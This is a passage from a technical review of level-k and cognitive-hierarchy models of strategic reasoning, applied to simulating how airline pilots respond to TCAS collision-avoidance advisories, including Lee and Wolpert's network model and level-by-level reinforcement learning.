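In some games, the modeller can instead choose an action that seems obvious as the level-0 behaviour. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) did this for their 11–20 money request game, in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a large bonus. The natural level-0 request is 20, the maximum, so a level-1 player asks for 19 and a level-2 player for 18. Economists have also used an honest bid as the level-0 action in auctions.

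Following an advisory is the obvious action in a cockpit. An advisory has a stronger pull than a large number on a list, because the crew hears it as an order and has trained to obey it. Holding course appeals to pilots because it requires no decision. The guessing games and payoff tables contain neither an instruction to follow nor a course to hold, so a model builder can't use them to estimate how strongly either one attracts pilots.

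### Whether a level-0 rule carries over to another game

A model can predict how pilots will respond to a new advisory or display only if its level-0 rule, fitted under the old design, still holds under the new one. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) tested this kind of transfer in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, using games where it should have been easy.

The 280 participants, students at the University of East Anglia, saw rows of four or eight labelled boxes and each chose one. Usually one label was the odd one out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Coordinators won if both players chose the same box, and "discoordinators" won if they chose different ones. In a third game, a seeker tried to choose the same box as a hider, who tried to choose a different one. All the boxes were worth the same, so a level-0 player could base a choice only on the labels,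 which were the same in every game.

Coordinators mostly chose the odd item. If level-k theory is right, level-0 players must favour it too, because coordinators at every higher level copy the choice they expect from the level below. It then follows, for example, that a level-1 seeker should choose the odd item and a level-1 hider should avoid it.

| Role | Levels that should choose the odd item | Chose it, four boxes | Chose it, eight boxes |
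|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Discoordinator | 2, 4 | 22.8% | 15.4% |
| Hider | 3, 4 | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Seeker | 1, 4 | 27.5% | 25.3% |

Each level from 1 to 4 appears in at least one of the last three rows, so whatever the mix of levels, discoordinators, hiders and seekers should on average choose the odd item at least a third of the time. Allowing for mistakes at the rate seen among coordinators lowers this minimum to 31.0% with four boxes and 27.6% with eight. The participants' averages were well below that, at 21.8% and 16.4%. Hiders and discoordinators also chose the odd item noticeably less often with eight boxes than with four, although the theory implies that the number of boxes should make almost no difference.

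Strictly, this result rejects three assumptions taken together: that people follow level-k, that level 0 is the same in every role, and that the mix of levels is the same in every role. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues argue that plausible differences in the mix would not make the other two assumptions fit the data. They tested only level-k in the narrow sense, but they think finding a portable level 0 is an equally serious problem for the cognitive hierarchy.

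Crawford and Iriberri fitted a level-k model to hide-and-seek data and found that it explained a surprising pattern, in which hiders and seekers both favoured the least noticeable box. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues counted 18 patterns of that general kind that the data could have shown and found that a plausible level-k model could have matched seven, so a good fit was weaker evidence for the model than it seemed. Crawford's *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* answers the criticism and suggests a way forward.

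Boxes with equal payoffs are an extreme case, since the actions in an encounter differ in their consequences, including danger, as well as in name. The experiment still gives a model builder good reason to write down the level-0 rule before looking at the data and to test it under at least two designs. If the rule needs adjusting for each design, the model can describe pilots' behaviour but can't predict how they would behave under a new one.

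### The mix of levels

Choices in Nagel's guessing game could not show whether people reasoned in levels or first ruled out senseless numbers. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed 16 games to separate such rules. They varied the parameters from game to game so that each of the leading rules implied a very different series of guesses. They also made people look up the payoff parameters, and recorded these searches as well as the guesses. Most people understood the games and tried to earn as much as they could, but many had a simplified picture of what others would do. A level-k model explained the predictable part of people's departures from equilibrium well. These results are considerably stronger evidence for reasoning in steps than a cluster of choices in a single game.

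The best-known figure for the mix of levels is still the tau of 1.5 from Camerer and colleagues. *Cognitive Hierarchy* (2005), a follow-up by Chong, Camerer and Ho, further supported their Poisson distribution of levels.

Wright and Leyton-Brown re-estimated tau from ten data sets and found a much lower value. For the cognitive hierarchy without noise, tau lies between 0.70 and 0.76 with more than 99% probability. Only one data set, among the smallest, supported a value near 1.5. Most of the games had just three actions per player, which might hide higher levels, so they also estimated tau from the four games with more than five actions and got an even lower value, 0.22.

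These estimates imply very different populations. In the first two rows of the table, the shares follow from tau by the Poisson formula. In the other rows, Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate of the level-0 share determines tau and the other shares.

| Model | Level-0 rule | Tau | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy, as first recommended | random | 1.5 | 22% | 33% | 25% | 19% |
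| Cognitive hierarchy, estimated again | random | 0.7 | 48% | 35% | 13% | 4% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with noisy choice | random | 1.1 | 32% | 36% | 21% | 11% |
| The same | four rules of thumb | 1.0 | 37% | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| The same | four rules, also in graded form | 0.5 | 58% | 32% | 9% | 2% |

Part of the difference between the second and third rows comes from how the models handle errors. In the cognitive hierarchy without noise, only level-0 players can make errors, so every error is counted as a level-0 choice. Allowing higher-level players to make errors too lowers the level-0 share, but it stays near a third. Quantal level-k gives a similar estimate, with 32% at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Plain level-k with a fixed error rate puts 18% at level 0, but the plausible range runs from 1% to 42% because a random error and a random level-0 choice look the same in the data.

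Earlier estimates of the level-0 share varied just as widely. Stahl and Wilson put it at zero in 1994 and at 17% in 1995. Burchardi and Penczynski found 37% when they fitted a model to people's choices, and between 20% and 42% when they used the messages. Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that many people choose without thinking about the other player's decision, contrary to the common view that level 0 exists only in other players' minds. The messages support this conclusion, since they don't depend on a fitted model in the same way, but the exact share is much less certain.

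The last three rows cover the same people and choices, and differ only in how the modeller defines level 0. With a better account of unreflective behaviour, the modeller can classify as level 0 some choices that previously counted as reasoning or error. Someone building a model therefore can't combine the level mix from one study with a level-0 rule from another source. For example, there is no laboratory estimate of the mix for a model that assumes level-0 pilots obey TCAS.

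The three-action encounter shows how much this could matter. Suppose the mix is 60% level 0, 30% level 1 and 10% level 2, close to the last row of the table. If level-0 pilots choose at random, the predicted collision rate falls from 51% to 38%. If they hold course, it rises from 52% to 58%. If they usually follow the advisory, it falls from 10% to 3%, because fewer pilots decide to leave the manoeuvre to the other crew.

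### How large the differences in accuracy are

Wright and Leyton-Brown scored level-k and related models by how many times more probable the observed choices were under each model than under random guessing. The cognitive hierarchy scored about 10^90, the original quantal level-k 10^108.7, and their recommended two-parameter model 10^110.5. The most accurate variant they tried had seven parameters and scored 10^113.5.

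Such numbers arise because the score multiplies the probabilities of about 1,400 choices in each test. For a single choice, the cognitive hierarchy gives on average about 16% more probability to what the person did than random guessing does, and the other three models give 20% or 21% more. With this much data, the gap between 16% and 20% is well established, but it is small for any one decision. Even the best of these models leaves an individual's choice very uncertain, so a planner should use the whole predicted distribution, not only the most likely action.

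A close fit to old data was also a poor guide to how well a model would predict new games. When Wright and Leyton-Brown ranked the models within a data set, a model kept the same rank from the games used for fitting to the new games only 45% of the time. One version of quantal level-k with four levels ranked fifth on the games used to fit it and fourteenth on the new ones.

Manning and Horton tested their language-model simulations on data that differed more from the data used to fit them. They fitted their mixture of GPT-4o agents to fewer than 200 human choices in the original 11–20 game. They then drew the games for their experiment at random from 883,320 variants, which differed in the range of numbers, the bonus and the way players received money. Some variants rewarded cooperation, while in others one player's gain was the other's loss. In the average game, the mixture assigned people's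 choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without special instructions.

The mixture beat the cognitive hierarchy by more than it beat Nash equilibrium, so equilibrium seems to have been a better formula than the cognitive hierarchy in these games. Wright and Leyton-Brown found the opposite in their games. A modeller therefore can't assume that the formula that works better on one collection of games will also work better on another.

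Manning and Horton also tried instructions with no basis in theory, telling some agents to act as historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types and others to favour particular numbers. These agents could sometimes match people's choices in one version of the game but failed in others, whereas agents told to reason to different depths also matched people's choices in the other versions. This gives some support to level-k as a description of what stays constant between similar games. However, all of these games were variants of one number game, and they differ from each other much less than a laboratory game differs from flying an aircraft.

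*ElementaryNet* (2025) names GameNet, a neural network that Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced in 2016, as the most accurate predictor of one-off choices from a payoff table. Networks of this kind can serve as benchmarks for simpler models. If a network predicts the same people much better, the simpler model has missed regularities in their behaviour. *ElementaryNet* itself presents a network restricted to non-strategic behaviour, which could replace a handwritten level-0 rule. Both uses require records of many human choices, and close encounters between aircraft are too rare to supply them.

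### Whether a level belongs to the person or the situation

If each person had a fixed level, a builder could test pilots once, with any convenient game, and use the results everywhere. Some evidence supports fixed levels. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite several experiments in which people's apparent levels were surprisingly stable. Danz and colleagues (2012) estimated each person's level from their choices and again from their stated beliefs, and the two estimates mostly agreed.

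The most recent evidence comes from *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026), a study of 394 students at Purdue University. The students played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each against a randomly chosen partner. In each round, a player could cooperate or defect. Defecting always paid more in that round, but mutual cooperation paid more than mutual defection, and after each round there was a 75% chance of another. If the game had only one round, everyone at level 1 or above would defect, so their choices would not distinguish between those levels. Gill and Rosokha therefore had the students choose one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games, students also stated what they expected others to choose.

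These beliefs were essential for telling the levels apart. One student may choose always to defect because they think others pick their strategies at random, which is level-1 reasoning. Another may choose the same strategy because they expect others always to defect, which is level-2 reasoning. Gill and Rosokha counted a student as level 1 only if the stated belief was close to random and the strategy was close to a best response to that belief. They defined level 2 in the same way, but with a belief that others reason at level 1. "Close" meant that the student lost at most a certain proportion of the possible payoff. If this limit is too strict, hardly anyone fits the model, and if it is too generous, many people fit both levels, so they set it where the largest share of students fitted exactly one level.

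A substantial fraction of the students fitted level 1 or level 2. Those who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2, which suggests that a level is partly a trait of the person. Most earlier studies agree, although *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, by Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), found mostly no such link. Experience also changes the mix, since Gill and Rosokha found more students at level 2 in the last game than in the first. Depth had hardly changed over four rounds of Nagel's guessing game, but the students at Purdue played many more games and had more to learn about what their partners might do.

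Friedman (2019) found that people in different roles of the same game had different errors in their beliefs. Those whose payoffs were more lopsided seemed to reason more strategically. In an encounter between an airliner and a small unmanned aircraft, or between a crew with an advisory and one without, the two sides face very different payoffs. Assuming the same mix of levels for both may therefore be wrong, even if they come from the same population.

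Alaoui and Penta (2016) offer an explanation for such shifts. In their model, a person chooses whether to think further rather than having a fixed depth of reasoning, and higher stakes can make another step worth the effort. The person's action also depends on how far they expect the opponent to reason, so someone capable of three steps may act on fewer against an opponent they consider naive. On this account, a level estimated from behaviour reflects a person's ability, incentives and opinion of the opponent. A pilot might act at a different level towards an unmanned aircraft than towards another airline crew because of what the pilot believes about the unmanned aircraft's software.

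### What a builder can borrow for pilots

The general form of the model transfers best to new settings. Across many kinds of games, models predict people's choices better when they allow for errors, differences between people and a few steps of reasoning. Most of the estimates put most people at levels 0 to 2, so a first model of pilots could reasonably stop at level 2 or 3. It makes sense to run the model with a wide range of mixes, from almost no level-0 pilots to more than half. If a design looks safe only in part of that range, its safety depends on the share of level-0 pilots, which nobody has measured.

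The particular values are much harder to borrow. In the ten data sets that Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled, no participant could earn more than about $36. Higher stakes might lead pilots to reason further. Time pressure probably has the opposite effect. Gill and Rosokha cite two studies which found that people who reason at higher levels think for longer, and TCAS allows a pilot only five seconds to begin a manoeuvre. A rushed pilot may fall back on level 0, which is more likely to be a rehearsed response than the near-random guess an untrained student might make.

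Training itself may affect how people choose. Equilibrium predicted choices unusually well in one of the ten data sets, and Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect this was because the participants were fourth- and fifth-year finance and accounting students. If a few years of business courses can make that much difference, results from students in general may not predict how professionals who practise for emergencies will behave.

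A builder therefore has to measure level 0, the mix and the precision of choice afresh, all in the same model, using pilots under realistic time limits. Actions alone won't be enough, because two pilots may both descend on hearing "descend", one out of habit and the other because they expect the opposite crew to climb, and they will behave differently once they see the other aircraft descending too. Researchers could pause a simulator and ask pilots what they expect the other crew to do, as Gill and Rosokha asked their students. Airline crews also explain their reasoning to each other without being asked, much like Burchardi and Penczynski's teams of two. At Überlingen, the instructor's remark that the controller was guiding them down is better evidence of why the crew descended than the flight path is.

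## Building a model of one encounter with a warning system

In the climb-or-descend games, each pilot had two or three actions and knew exactly where both aircraft were. A real pilot can choose among many rates of climb, may see the other aircraft poorly or not at all, and hears an advisory that TCAS has calculated from imperfect measurements. Lee and Wolpert's 2011 model includes all of this. They wanted to replace the designers' assumption that pilots follow every advisory exactly, because radar recordings from the Boston area showed that pilots had fully complied with only 13% of advisories. They interviewed real pilots to learn what pilots care about in an encounter, but all their results come from simulated ones.

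### The network

Lee and Wolpert call their framework a semi network-form game. It extends the Bayesian network, a diagram in which every uncertain quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities directly affect others. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each possible value, given the values of the nodes with arrows leading into it. In a semi network-form game, only machines and physical processes have such rules. Each human decision has a utility function instead, and the modeller uses game theory to work out the probabilities of the possible choices.

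The formal definition has five parts:

- a diagram of nodes and arrows, with no loops
- the set of possible values for each node
- a utility function for each player, which may depend on any node in the network
- a list of which node each player controls, with exactly one per player
- a probability rule for every other node

The limit of one decision per player is what makes the game "semi". In the full network-form game, a player can control several nodes.

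For two aircraft, the network contains these nodes, and all but the first and last exist once for each aircraft:

| Node | What it holds | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| True state | both aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, the pilots' current commands, and coordination messages between the TCAS units | the previous moment |
| TCAS reading | horizontal distance and how fast it is changing, relative height and vertical speed, own altitude | the true state, plus random error |
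| Advisory | none, level off, or climb or descend at 25 or 42 feet per second | simplified TCAS logic applied to the reading |
| Pilot's view | a copy of the true state | the true state, plus random error |
| Decision | a target vertical speed between −50 and 50 feet per second | level-k reasoning |
| Outcome | where both aircraft go next | a simple simulation of flight |

A rate of 25 feet per second is the usual 1,500 feet per minute, and 42 is about 2,500.

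The arrows also determine what each pilot knows. Only the pilot's own view and advisory have arrows into the decision, so the pilot has to infer everything else, including what the other pilot has seen, heard and decided. The modeller uses game theory to represent this inference, but doesn't have to use level-k. *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Wolpert and colleagues, 2012) points out that one could solve the same network for a Nash or quantal response equilibrium, though the calculation might be impractical.

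### What the simulated pilots want

The pilots whom Lee and Wolpert interviewed had three main priorities when deciding how to react to an advisory. They would do whatever was necessary to avoid a collision. They preferred to stay on course, since leaving it costs time, fuel and effort. And when they were unsure, they were inclined to do what TCAS told them. The utility of pilot i has one term for each:

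u_i = α₁ log(δ + d_min) − α₂ |ż − a_i| − α₃ |T_i − a_i|

d_min is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the encounter, ż is the aircraft's current vertical speed, a_i is the vertical speed the pilot chooses, and T_i is the one TCAS advises. The small constant δ keeps the logarithm finite if the aircraft touch. Because of the logarithm, increasing the separation from 100 to 200 feet is worth about as much as increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000 feet.

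Lee and Wolpert set the three weights by hand, with α₁ the largest and α₃ the smallest, and used the same weights for all pilots. They left learning the weights from data to separate research.

Because α₂ is larger than α₃, the wish to obey can never move a simulated pilot by itself. Each foot per second of movement towards the advised rate subtracts α₂ from the pilot's utility and adds only α₃. A pilot who thinks a manoeuvre will make no difference to separation therefore keeps the present vertical speed. This fits a pilot who ignores an alarm as false, but it fits less well with the interviews, in which uncertain pilots leaned towards following the advisory.

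The size of α₁ matters too, and its rank among the weights is a poor guide to its effect, because α₁ multiplies the logarithm of a distance while the other weights multiply speeds. Suppose two aircraft are flying level on an exact collision course, and TCAS advises one to climb and the other to descend, both at 25 feet per second. Each has 15 seconds to move vertically before they would meet. Suppose also that the weights are 30, 2 and 1 (all invented), and leave aside the time needed to accelerate. Climbing one foot per second faster adds 30 divided by the difference between the two aircraft's vertical speeds to the pilot's utility, and subtracts 2 − 1 = 1. The pilot therefore benefits from climbing faster until that difference reaches 30 feet per second or the climb reaches the advised rate. Above the advised rate, each further foot per second subtracts 3.

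Pilots therefore climb more slowly the more fully they expect the other crew to comply. A pilot who expects the other aircraft to stay level climbs at the full 25 feet per second. A pilot who expects it to descend at 25 feet per second climbs at only 5, because the other aircraft's descent would provide most of the separation.

### How a simulated pilot decides

To find an exact best response, a pilot would have to average over every possible position of the other aircraft and everything its pilot might have seen and decided. Lee and Wolpert assume that pilots behave as if they estimate this average from a few samples. They combine level-k with satisficing, the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon's idea that people simplify their options and settle for one that is good enough. The result is what they call a relaxed strategy. A pilot at level K proceeds as follows:

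1. Draw M candidate vertical speeds at random from a "satisficing distribution", and drop any duplicates.
2. For each candidate, imagine M′ complete versions of the encounter that fit what the pilot has seen and heard. In each version, the other pilot acts as a level K − 1 pilot would.
3. Work out the utility in each version and take the average.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

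The imagined pilot goes through the same steps one level lower, and so on down to level 0.

M and M′ measure how rational the pilot is. M is the number of options the pilot considers, and M′ is the number of scenarios in which the pilot tries each one. If both are unlimited, the pilot finds the exact best response. If M is 1, the pilot takes the first option that comes up.

Lee and Wolpert set M to 5 and drew the candidates uniformly at random between −50 and 50 feet per second. If a pilot wants only to match an advisory to climb at 25 feet per second, the closest of five candidates will miss the advised rate by 8.5 feet per second on average, or about 500 feet per minute. Once in every 32 decisions, on average, all five candidates will be descents, so the pilot will fly against the advisory however dangerous that is. With M at 10, this would happen about once in a thousand decisions. Logit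 choice had the opposite problem, predicting almost no mistakes when the stakes were high. Sampling does produce serious errors in dangerous moments, but how often depends on M, which nobody has measured in pilots.

### Reusing the samples

A pilot who imagines only M′ encounters per candidate may prefer the worse option because its samples happened to be luckier. Lee and Wolpert illustrate this with a game in which Bob and Nature each name a number, and Bob's utility is his number minus Nature's. Naming 2 is always better for Bob than naming 1. But if Nature's numbers have a standard deviation of 10 and Bob tests each option against a separate set of ten draws, he will pick the worse number about 41% of the time. If he uses the same ten draws for both options, Nature's numbers cancel out and he always picks 2.

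The general reason is that the variance of a difference between two estimates is

Var(x − y) = Var(x) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y)

and shared samples usually make the covariance positive. Lee and Wolpert call the version with shared samples a d-relaxed strategy, after d-separation, the property of a network that shows which nodes a decision cannot affect. In an encounter, the other pilot decides at the same moment, so that pilot's view, advisory and decision cannot depend on the candidate being tried. The program draws them once, uses them for all five candidates, and recalculates only the flight paths.

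Using a technique that reduces sampling error saves computing time, but it also makes the simulated pilot more competent, because sampling error in this model represents human limits. Lee and Wolpert note that the versions with and without the technique do not in general produce the same behaviour.

The calculation needed two more changes to be practical. Each imagined encounter has to fit what the pilot has seen, but a random draw almost never matches a continuous measurement exactly. The program therefore keeps encounters that do not match and weights each by how likely the pilot's observations would be in it. Most would still get zero weight, because TCAS would have given different advice in them. So the program draws encounters close to the true state, which is available to the simulator but not to the pilot, and adjusts the weights to compensate. It continues until it has M′ usable encounters.

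The adjusted weights give the right average over very many repetitions. But the sampled positions have standard deviations of only 5 feet horizontally and 2 feet vertically around the true position, while the errors in the pilot's view have standard deviations of 100 and 20 feet. A few samples so close to the truth can hardly represent that much uncertainty, so the simulated pilots probably act on better information than they should. Raising M′ would help, but it would also make the pilots think more carefully, and a user could not easily tell which effect had changed the results.

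### What each extra level costs

When a level-K player samples the network, every other player has to do the same at level K − 1. Lee and Wolpert count one round of sampling as one unit of work. With N players, all at level K, the total is

N × [1 + (N − 1) + (N − 1)² + … + (N − 1)^(K − 1)]

which grows roughly as N^K:

| Pilots | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
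| 10 | 10 | 100 | 910 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 122,550 |

The amount of computation therefore grows polynomially with the number of players and exponentially with the number of levels. It is manageable when levels are low, and laboratory estimates of people's levels are also low.

The table counts only rounds of sampling, so it understates the computation that a third level requires for two pilots. In an encounter, the other pilot sees something slightly different in each imagined version and so needs a separate decision in each. With five candidates and ten versions, a level-1 decision requires 50 projected flight paths. A level-2 decision requires 50 of its own plus 50 for each of ten level-1 decisions, or 550 in total. A level-3 decision requires 5,550. At level 2, two pilots need 1,100 projections per encounter, or about two million for 1,800 encounters, not counting the imagined encounters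 that the program throws away.

### The settings and a complete run

Lee and Wolpert chose all of the following by hand:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Level of every pilot, K | 2 |
| Candidate moves, M | 5 |
| Imagined encounters, M′ | 10 |
| Satisficing distribution | uniform over all vertical speeds from −50 to 50 feet per second |
| Level-0 behaviour | normal distribution around the advised rate, with a standard deviation of 20 feet per second |
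| Decisions per pilot | one, on receiving the first advisory |
| Delay before the aircraft responds | 5 seconds |
| Strengthened or reversed advisories | none; the researchers discarded encounters that would have had them |

An earlier workshop paper, *Game Theoretic Modeling of Human Behavior in Mid-Air Encounters*, gives the same values for M and M′.

Each run begins with a randomly generated encounter in which the aircraft are 40 to 60 seconds from collision. At every time step, the program samples the TCAS readings and the pilots' views, and checks whether either TCAS unit issues an advisory. Each aircraft flies straight until its pilot receives one. The pilot then picks a vertical speed by the procedure above and keeps that choice until the run ends. The aircraft starts to change speed five seconds after the pilot chooses. The run stops when the aircraft have passed each other or come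 within NMAC distance. The run's score is the smallest distance between the aircraft, or zero if there was an NMAC. Lee and Wolpert call this score social welfare because it represents what the designer of the whole system wants.

The level-0 rule is one of the more defensible settings because it is based on the advisory the crew has just heard. When the advisory is to climb at 25 feet per second, a level-0 pilot descends about 11% of the time, which is roughly consistent with the 90% obedience rate in the earlier examples.

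If pilots follow this rule with the invented weights and can evaluate every option exactly, a level-1 pilot allows for the spread in level-0 behaviour and climbs at about 13 feet per second. A level-2 pilot expects the other pilot to descend at 13 and so climbs at 17. Two level-2 pilots would pass about 510 feet apart, compared with 750 feet if both followed their TCAS advisories. This looks like the most common response in the Boston recordings, where pilots usually moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently. If α₁ is 60 instead of 30, however, every pilot above level 0 follows the advisory exactly, so a modeller who sets the weights by hand comes close to choosing the rate of compliance directly.

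### What changed the separation between aircraft

Lee and Wolpert varied the settings two at a time and averaged the score over 1,800 simulated encounters for each combination. Most of the results were unsurprising. Separation increased when pilots cared more about avoiding a collision or less about staying on course, and when they considered more options and scenarios. It also increased when TCAS protected a larger zone around each aircraft.

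Separation fell much faster when Lee and Wolpert multiplied the errors in the pilots' view than when they multiplied those in the TCAS sensors. They concluded that the simulated pilots get more information from their general observations than from the advisory, and suggested that such a result could help a funder choose between better cockpit displays and better sensors.

Spending money on this basis would be risky, because the assumptions favour what pilots see over what TCAS measures. Simulated pilots see the entire situation with only small errors, including the other aircraft's speed and heading, even when that aircraft is far away or behind them. Their typical error in judging its height is 20 feet. But the TCAS measurements reach them only as one of six possible advisories, and the utility function gives its smallest weight to obeying the advisory. A pilot in cloud, who cannot see outside,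 might depend on TCAS far more.

The score can also mislead. Suppose a design adds 100 feet of separation in 99 encounters out of 100 but turns a 1,000-foot miss into an NMAC in the last one. The average rises by 89 feet, although the design has caused an NMAC. A planner should therefore count NMACs separately, which may take far more than 1,800 encounters.

The score also includes no penalty for unnecessary alerts, so a larger protected zone looks better than it is. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite US radar data in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft already had a safe 500 feet of vertical separation. The simulation generates only aircraft on a collision course, so it leaves out the harmless alerts that make up much of a real pilot's experience. Lee and Wolpert themselves argue that a pilot can rationally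 ignore an alarm that is often false. To test that argument, a user would need to add harmless encounters and let the simulated pilots account for how common such encounters are.

### The trial of horizontal advisories

Lee and Wolpert also used their model to study the possible benefit of having TCAS advise turns as well as climbs and descents. They assumed TCAS could measure the other aircraft's heading well enough, allowed the simulated pilots to turn, and kept the existing vertical advice.

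To simplify the problem, Lee and Wolpert fixed the first advisory as an instruction to hold heading. For the second aircraft, the program tried five options: a hard or moderate turn to the left or right, or no turn. It simulated the rest of the encounter several times under each option, with the pilots responding as the model predicts, and recommended the option with the greatest expected separation. Compared with telling both aircraft to hold their heading, this search increased average separation and shifted the whole distribution of outcomes upwards.

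Some improvement was almost guaranteed. "No turn" was one of the five options, so apart from sampling error, the search could not do worse on average than never advising a turn. Lee and Wolpert also used the same pilot model to choose the advisories and to evaluate them. The trial therefore shows how large the benefit would be if real pilots behaved like the simulated ones, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they didn't.

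In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer measured what happens when pilots respond differently from the model used to design their warning system. They designed a system for pilots who always respond after a fixed delay and tested it in half a million simulated encounters. Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) increased by 142% when they replaced these pilots with ones who responded randomly. A system designed for the random pilots had 18% fewer NMACs with the fixed-delay pilots than with the random ones. None of these pilots reasoned about the other crew, but the same test would suit a design based on level-k. A planner can choose the advisories with one pilot model and then evaluate them with several others.

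Lee and Wolpert's main aim was to demonstrate the method, and they did not offer the trial as a design for a new TCAS. They warn that their models are simplified and their parameters uncalibrated, and say that further studies should verify the findings.

### How the other simplifications could mislead

The fixed five-second delay leaves out part of the problem Lee and Wolpert set out to study, because pilots in their model can respond too weakly or in the wrong direction, but never late. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer also tested a random delay, in which a pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding each second and the average delay is still five seconds. With these pilots, TCAS had 2.7 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, up from 1.1 with a fixed delay. Some of that increase may come from revised advisories, to which the random pilots responded unreliably. Still, a model with the right average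 delay can understate the risk.

Putting every pilot at level 2 also hides a source of danger. Each simulated pilot wrongly believes the other is at level 1, the same mistake that made two level-2 pilots collide in the earlier three-action game. A user should run the encounter model with a mix of levels and with different weights for the two pilots. Neither requires changing the network.

Lee and Wolpert discarded encounters with strengthened or reversed advisories because pilots react differently to a second advisory, especially one that contradicts the first. A faithful model might need separate rules for each. Londner and Moss give the standard assumption for later advisories as a delay of 2.5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.35 g, compared with 5 seconds and 0.25 g for the first. But this also assumes that pilots always comply, and the model was built to avoid that assumption.

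These encounters are uncommon, but leaving them out could exclude most of the failures. In Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's simulations, TCAS strengthened about 3% of its advisories and reversed about half a percent, while NMACs were far rarer, occurring in at most about one in every 1,700 encounters with an alert. The excluded encounters are also likely to be dangerous, because TCAS revises its advice when the first advisory isn't working.

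### One decision, made at the same moment

The model assumes that each pilot decides once, without seeing what the other is doing. This is the assumption most likely to mislead a user. In the workshop paper, Lee and Wolpert say they made it for computational simplicity. They later defended it as a reasonable approximation, because encounters are short and neither pilot can see the other's manoeuvre until the crew and the aircraft have had time to respond.

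That defence is stronger for some encounters than for others. With 15 seconds' warning and a five-second delay, a pilot has little time to notice that the other aircraft is going the wrong way and respond. At Überlingen, the crews had about 35 seconds after the first advisories, and both TCAS units strengthened their advice in that time. The Tupolev was also descending before its first advisory, so Lee and Wolpert's program, in which aircraft fly straight until then, could not have produced this accident. They would also have discarded any simulated encounter that resembled it.

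The error can make the predicted collision rate too high or too low. The rate is too high if real pilots who see that both aircraft are descending correct the mistake. It is too low if both pilots correct it at once and end up in conflict again, or if they abandon a manoeuvre that was working. A user therefore cannot treat the rate as an upper or a lower limit. The model also cannot be used to test whether a better reversal logic, such as the one in TCAS version 7.1, would help, because a modelled pilot who has already decided never hears the reversal.

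The assumption becomes hard to defend over longer periods. In *Using Game Theoretic Models to Predict Pilot Behavior*, Yildiz, Lee and Brat used LibNFG, NASA's open-source software, to apply the same framework to two aircraft approaching a point where their routes merge before landing. Each simulated pilot wants to arrive first, keep a safe distance and avoid being diverted by the controller. Both choose a new speed at the same moment and keep it for 15 minutes. When Yildiz and colleagues raised the speed limit at the merging point from 250 to 300 knots, the number of diverted aircraft fell from 211 to 135. But pilots who can follow each other's position and speed over a data link for 15 minutes would surely adjust their own speed more than once, which could make the reduction larger or smaller.

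According to *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), the usual form of *level-k* has worked well for one-off interactions but does not account for people revising their assumptions about each other as they interact. A level-2 pilot who expects the other aircraft to descend gently, and sees it climb instead, has learned something about its pilot, but can use it only if the model includes a later decision.

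The direct remedy is to copy the network once for every moment at which a pilot could decide, and to treat each pilot's past and future selves as separate players. Lee and colleagues found that this becomes too slow beyond a few time steps, because the computation at level K grows as the number of decisions to the power K. If two pilots could each reconsider once a second for 20 seconds, the network would contain 40 decisions, and the number of sampling rounds at level 2 would rise from 4 to 1,600.

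## Modelling decisions over time and in crowded airspace

Copying the network for every moment when a pilot might make a decision is too slow, so models of longer encounters instead compute a policy, which gives the probability of each action for anything the pilot might observe. A simulated pilot uses the same policy every few seconds, so it can react when the other aircraft turns, climbs or keeps approaching. Researchers have used this method to simulate up to 188 pilots at once, with no real pilots taking part.

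### Training one level at a time

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. A program tries actions in a simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that led to more reward. It counts later rewards as well as immediate ones, so it can learn that a small turn now avoids a large one later.

If many pilots learned at the same time, each would be adapting to others who were still changing. Level-k reasoning removes this difficulty by fixing what everyone else does. Albaba and Yildiz (2019), in *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems*, describe the procedure:

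1. Choose a level-0 policy, such as flying straight on.
2. Give that policy to every pilot in the simulation except one.
3. Train the remaining pilot by reinforcement learning, and call the result level 1.
4. Give the level-1 policy to all the others, train one pilot again, and call the result level 2. Repeat for as many levels as needed.
5. Give each pilot one of the finished policies, in the chosen level mix, and run the scenario of interest.

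The other pilots' policies stay fixed during a training run, so the trainee treats them as part of the environment, like the physics of flight. Reaching level 2 takes two training runs, whether there are two pilots or 200, although each run is slower in busier airspace. In Lee and Wolpert's network, the amount of computation grew exponentially with the number of levels.

The program keeps a table of values. Q(m, a) is its estimate of the total reward a pilot can expect after observing m and taking action a. The policy starts with every action equally likely, and then moves in small steps towards the action with the highest value:

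new π(a|m) = (1 − ε) × old π(a|m) + ε × π¹(a|m)

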